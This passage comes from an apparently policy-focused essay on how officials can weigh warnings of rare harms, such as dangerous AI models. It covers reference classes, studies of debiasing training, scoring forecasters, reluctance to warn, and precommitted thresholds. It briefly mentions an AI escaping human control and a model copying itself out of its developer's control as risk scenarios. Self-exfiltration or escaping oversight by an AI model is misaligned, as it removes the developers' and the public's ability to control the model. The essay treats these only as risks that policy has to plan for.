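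- the physicists who told the British government in 1940 that a uranium bomb was possible;
- the engineers who advised against launching the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather in 1986;
- the biologists who asked colleagues in 1974 to suspend some genetic-engineering experiments;
- the programmers who warned of the year 2000 bug;
- OpenAI's staff in 2019.

Suppose the supporter counts only the warnings about the bomb and the shuttle as right. For the table, suppose that both people start with the Beta(2,2) belief used earlier for false alarms, and that the company's test results are ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not.

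| Reference class | Warnings counted | Right | Starting probability | After the test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed doomsday predictions | 100 | 0 | 2% | 16% |
| Warnings from a technology's builders | 5 | 2 | 44% | 89% |

The sceptic and the supporter reach very different conclusions from the same evidence, and both use a faulty class of past cases. The sceptic's class is defined by the word "failed", which settles the result before anybody counts. The supporter's class leaves out most of the builders whose objections came to nothing, because nobody remembers them. With only five cases, changing one matters a good deal, and counting the year 2000 bug as a correct warning would raise the starting probability to 56 per cent.

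*The Outside View's Domain*, a dialogue about this kind of forecasting, contains the objection that reference classes work for cases almost as alike as tosses of the same coin, and fail when the cases have different internal mechanisms. That is a fair criticism of both lists. But another speaker in the dialogue points out that anyone who dislikes a forecast can say their own case is special.

An official can calculate the result for each reference class without settling which one is right. A cheap precaution that is worthwhile at 16 per cent is also worthwhile at 89 per cent, so the choice of class matters only for measures that need a probability between the two. Narrower questions also have better classes. Security researchers have reported software flaws for decades, and an official can find out how many proved real, but there is no such record for the claim that AI could escape human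 control.

### Training against bias

Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, tested whether a single training session could reduce common errors of judgement. In two experiments, with 278 and 269 people recruited in Pittsburgh, some participants watched a 30-minute video and others played a computer game for about an hour. Both explained the errors and how to avoid them, but only the game gave players practice and feedback on their own mistakes. Each experiment covered three errors. The table shows how much biased answers fell compared with a test before the session.

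| | Game | Video |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, straight afterwards | 46% | 19% |
| First experiment, 8 weeks later | 35% | 20% |
| Second experiment, straight afterwards | 32% | 26% |
| Second experiment, 12 weeks later | 24% | 19% |

The most relevant error was judging how likely something is by how closely it resembles a typical case, as the minister did when she thought of GPT-2. After twelve weeks, both the game and the video had reduced this error by about one standard deviation, which is a large effect.

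There was no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a similar test again. About a fifth of those who finished the session did not take the later test. Immediately after training, the people who watched the video were better at recognising the errors than those who played the game, but in the first experiment the video did much less than the game to stop people making them. A lecture on bias may therefore leave officials better at spotting other people's mistakes than at avoiding their own.

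Sellier et al. (2019) tested the game about confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, outside the laboratory with 290 graduate students. Some students played it before working on a business case in one of their courses, and others played it afterwards. The case was a disguised version of the decision to launch Challenger, and nobody told the students that it was connected to the game. Those who had already played were 29 per cent less likely to choose the worse option. Course schedules determined who played first, so the assignment was not random, and PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* acknowledges that this is a single field experiment.

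Intelligence agencies have trusted procedures more than games. The best-known procedure is the analysis of competing hypotheses. The US Army's *Red Team Handbook* (2012), from the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies, teaches it along with checks on assumptions and lists of signposts that would show a change. The handbook's editors revised it nearly every year after 2006 based on what users reported as helpful, but users seldom find out whether a procedure made them more accurate.

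An analyst using this procedure lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then scores how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation, from –2 to 2. The analyst adds up only the negative scores and prefers the explanation whose total is closest to zero. An explanation with four scores of 2 and one of –2 therefore ranks below one with three scores of 0, one of 1 and one of –1, although the evidence fits the first much better overall.

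Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested the procedure on 50 British intelligence analysts, randomly assigning half to learn and use it. The analysts had to work out which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe. Under Bayes' theorem, the most likely tribe had a probability of 46 per cent.

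| | Trained in the procedure (25) | Untrained (25) |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all the relevant evidence | 23 | 17 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 | 13 |
| Chose the likeliest tribe | 9 | 8 (of 24 who gave a clear answer) |

The procedure made analysts more thorough about the evidence but also made them forget the starting probability, and they were no more accurate overall. It also failed to improve probability judgements in a 2020 experiment, *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*.

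Neglecting the starting probability is especially dangerous with warnings of rare harms. The better laboratory in the earlier example caught 90 per cent of dangerous models, but only about 15.5 per cent of its warnings were true. An analyst who forgot how rare dangerous models were could easily assume that 90 per cent of the warnings were true.

### Warnings that officials can check

The people who issue warnings can make the official's job easier. The laboratory could rewrite its report on the water utilities like this:

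- If the developer releases the model on 1 March, there is a 10 per cent chance that by the following 1 March criminals will have used it to cut off water to at least 10,000 people for a day.
- If the utilities finish their repairs first, the chance falls to 2 per cent.
- The laboratory will withdraw the warning if two outside teams cannot reproduce its break-in within four weeks.

Each line gives officials information they would otherwise take from a precedent. The date stops a critic from calling the warning false in August. The minister can see from the probabilities that harm is unlikely but worth preventing. Stating probabilities improved decisions in LeClerc and Joslyn's road-salting experiment. The figure for repaired systems shows how much the laboratory thinks the precaution would achieve. The condition for withdrawal is the laboratory's answer to Alexander's question.

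Outside teams matter because the developer may want to hide a danger and the laboratory may want a bigger budget. An evaluator that depends on the developer for money or access is less useful as an outside check, since it could lose that support by publishing an unfavorable result.

Officials can also be taught how to respond when an unlikely harm does not occur. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* advises listeners to estimate the danger's current probability themselves and ask whether it is high enough to justify precautions. To do this well, they need a record of the source's past statements.

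A public record could use the Brier score, but rare harms make it hard to interpret. Suppose a source gives twenty separate warnings of a 10 per cent chance, and two of the harms occur, as one would expect. Its average score is 0.18. A sceptic who gave all twenty harms no chance would score 0.20, which is hardly worse. If none of the harms occurred, the sceptic would score a perfect 0 and the source 0.02. That would happen about 12 per cent of the time even if the source's probabilities were exactly right. A fair record therefore needs many warnings and should include the people who said there was nothing to worry about.

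Successful warnings are also hard to score. If ministers act on the laboratory's report and the utilities repair their software, the 10 per cent forecast can no longer be scored, because its condition was not met. Governments tend to act on the warnings they find most convincing, so a record of only the remaining ones could make a good source look worse than it is. The record keeper could reduce this distortion by also scoring forecasts of outcomes that precautions don't affect, such as whether another team reproduces the break-in.

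### Why people keep quiet

A public record could also discourage warnings. In ten studies with 5,342 participants, *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) found that people hesitate to warn of unlikely but very large dangers because they fear blame if nothing happens.

In one study, 397 Americans imagined being experts who saw a 5 per cent chance of a deadly new virus within three years and could recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine. Their willingness to warn, on a scale from 1 to 7, averaged 4.56 if the public would know who they were and 5.25 if they could stay anonymous. Other participants imagined a storm with either a 1 per cent chance of killing 100 million people or a 99 per cent chance of killing one million, so the expected number of deaths was about the same. They were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income to stay anonymous when the storm was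 unlikely.

Elected officials reacted in the same way. Caviola and colleagues asked 498 local policymakers in the United States to imagine warning the public about a loss of revenue, either an unlikely $100 million or an almost certain $1 million. The policymakers favoured anonymity more for the unlikely loss, but only by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In another study, 500 AI researchers expected more criticism for warning of an unlikely but severe AI danger than for warning of a likely and moderate one.

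These fears are justified. Participants thought a warning less justifiable if the danger had not materialised, and so did a sample of judges and lawyers. Warners' reputations suffered less if they had said how likely the danger was, which is a further reason to include a probability. People were also more willing to warn when others already had, so statements with many signatures may encourage warnings from people who would not have gone first.

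All the participants imagined a situation, and people who must risk their careers may behave differently. The finding that officials share the reluctance is still useful, because junior civil servants often have to pass a warning on to a minister.

Caviola and colleagues propose letting experts warn anonymously, with their arguments, evidence and qualifications made public. But officials cannot check an anonymous expert's past warnings, so anonymity conflicts with scoring experts on them. An independent office could resolve this by recording each expert's identity and publishing the score under a fixed pseudonym. Governments could also require experts to list every serious risk they see at regular intervals, including improbable ones. Experts answering a routine question have less reason to fear looking alarmist. No government has tried either arrangement.

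### Responses agreed in advance

Officials can also decide how they will respond before a warning arrives. For example, ministers might agree that if two independent teams use a new model to break into a public utility's control systems, the model's release will wait until utilities have made repairs, for up to twelve weeks. When a laboratory's report comes in, ministers then have to check whether those conditions have been met, and have much less reason to ask what the report reminds them of. President Ford's government had made no such agreement about when to leave the swine flu vaccine in storage. A precedent can still influence the threshold, but ministers would be setting it with more time and without a particular company's product in mind.

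Volcanologists can calculate warning thresholds. Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026, *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*) applied a forecasting program to past seismic records from five volcanoes, including Whakaari in New Zealand, where an eruption killed 22 people in 2019. For Whakaari, they assumed that a false alarm costs $0.5 million and that one missed eruption in five causes a $20 million loss, so a missed eruption costs $4 million on average, as much as eight false alarms.

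Acting whenever the program's output passed a chosen threshold would have cut total costs at Whakaari by about 36 per cent over the study period. At Ontake in Japan, where an eruption killed 63 people in 2014, the estimated cut was about 90 per cent despite 40 false alarms, though that figure depends on one eruption. At Ruapehu, another New Zealand volcano, no disaster occurred and the precautions would have cost more than doing nothing, so an official who looked only at Ruapehu would conclude that the alarms were a waste of money.

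These are calculations about what people could have done, and they assume that visitors obey every alert. Nobody has comparable records of past AI incidents, so a threshold for AI has to rest more on judgement. Working out the ratio of the two costs would still help ministers estimate roughly how many needless delays they should expect and defend.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published their own thresholds, which describe the abilities at which the company will add safeguards or hold back a model. Mengesha (2026) objects in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that these triggers operate inside each company and leave out awkward cases, such as a model that copies itself out of the company's control but fails to improve itself. Companies and governments might first discuss their plans with one another during an emergency.

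Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud companies, operators of essential services and government agencies would file plans stating what they will do if a given event happens and what resources they have set aside for it. An authority would compare the plans to find gaps, and a company that failed to act might lose a deposit. Mengesha expects resistance, because vague plans leave companies room to bargain, and admits that triggers set too low would produce false alarms and damage trust.

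A precise trigger seems to matter. In experiments modelled on climate change, groups had to pay jointly to avoid a disaster. People stopped contributing when they did not know where the danger point was, even though they wanted to cooperate. The registry is only a proposal.

### Who has tried these methods

The evidence about officials themselves is much thinner than the evidence about everyone else.

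| Method | Tested on | Were officials among them? |
|---|---|---|
| Neustadt and May's procedure | Nobody, in an experiment | – |
| Structured analogies | Experts on conflict | Not as a separate group |
| Several weighted cases | Private-equity decisions and past film revenues | No |
| Forecasting training | Volunteers in a tournament | Not as a separate group |
| Single-session training | Recruits in Pittsburgh and graduate students | No |
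| Analysis of competing hypotheses | British intelligence analysts, with 14 months' experience on average | Yes, and it did not help |
| Anonymous warning | Members of the public, AI researchers and US local policymakers | Yes, in imagined situations |
| Thresholds set from costs | Past records from five volcanoes | No |

The one procedure that researchers tested thoroughly on government staff is among the least successful. Its design may be partly responsible, since counting only negative marks is a poor way to weigh evidence, so better-designed methods might still work in government. The case also shows that an agency can teach a method for years without knowing whether it works.

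Lack of time limits all of these methods. Kennedy had about six days to compare Cuba with earlier crises before he told the public about the missiles. In April 2026 Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell called in the heads of the banks within days of hearing about Mythos, and that September the House of Representatives had four working days left when the extinction warnings arrived. Even the 36 hours that Sepp needed are hard to find in those conditions. Staff can do much of the work beforehand by keeping a page on each precedent that people are likely to mention, with the similarities, the differences and what actually happened. Thresholds save the most time because ministers have already debated when to act.

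Party interest is harder to deal with, because all these methods assume that the person using them wants an accurate answer. The forecasting tournaments scored volunteers on accuracy, while politicians answer to voters and party leaders. Someone who has already decided to oppose AI rules can list the similarities to GPT-2 and leave the differences blank. Assigning the two columns to advisers from opposing parties would make this harder, as would giving the job to an office that serves every party, such as the research services that many parliaments have. A senator could still ignore the result, but would have to defend the comparison against a published list of its weaknesses.

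A threshold constrains politicians a little more, since anyone who ignores it has to explain why they broke an agreement. But a threshold that only one party supports could disappear as quickly as President Biden's order on AI safety tests, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office.
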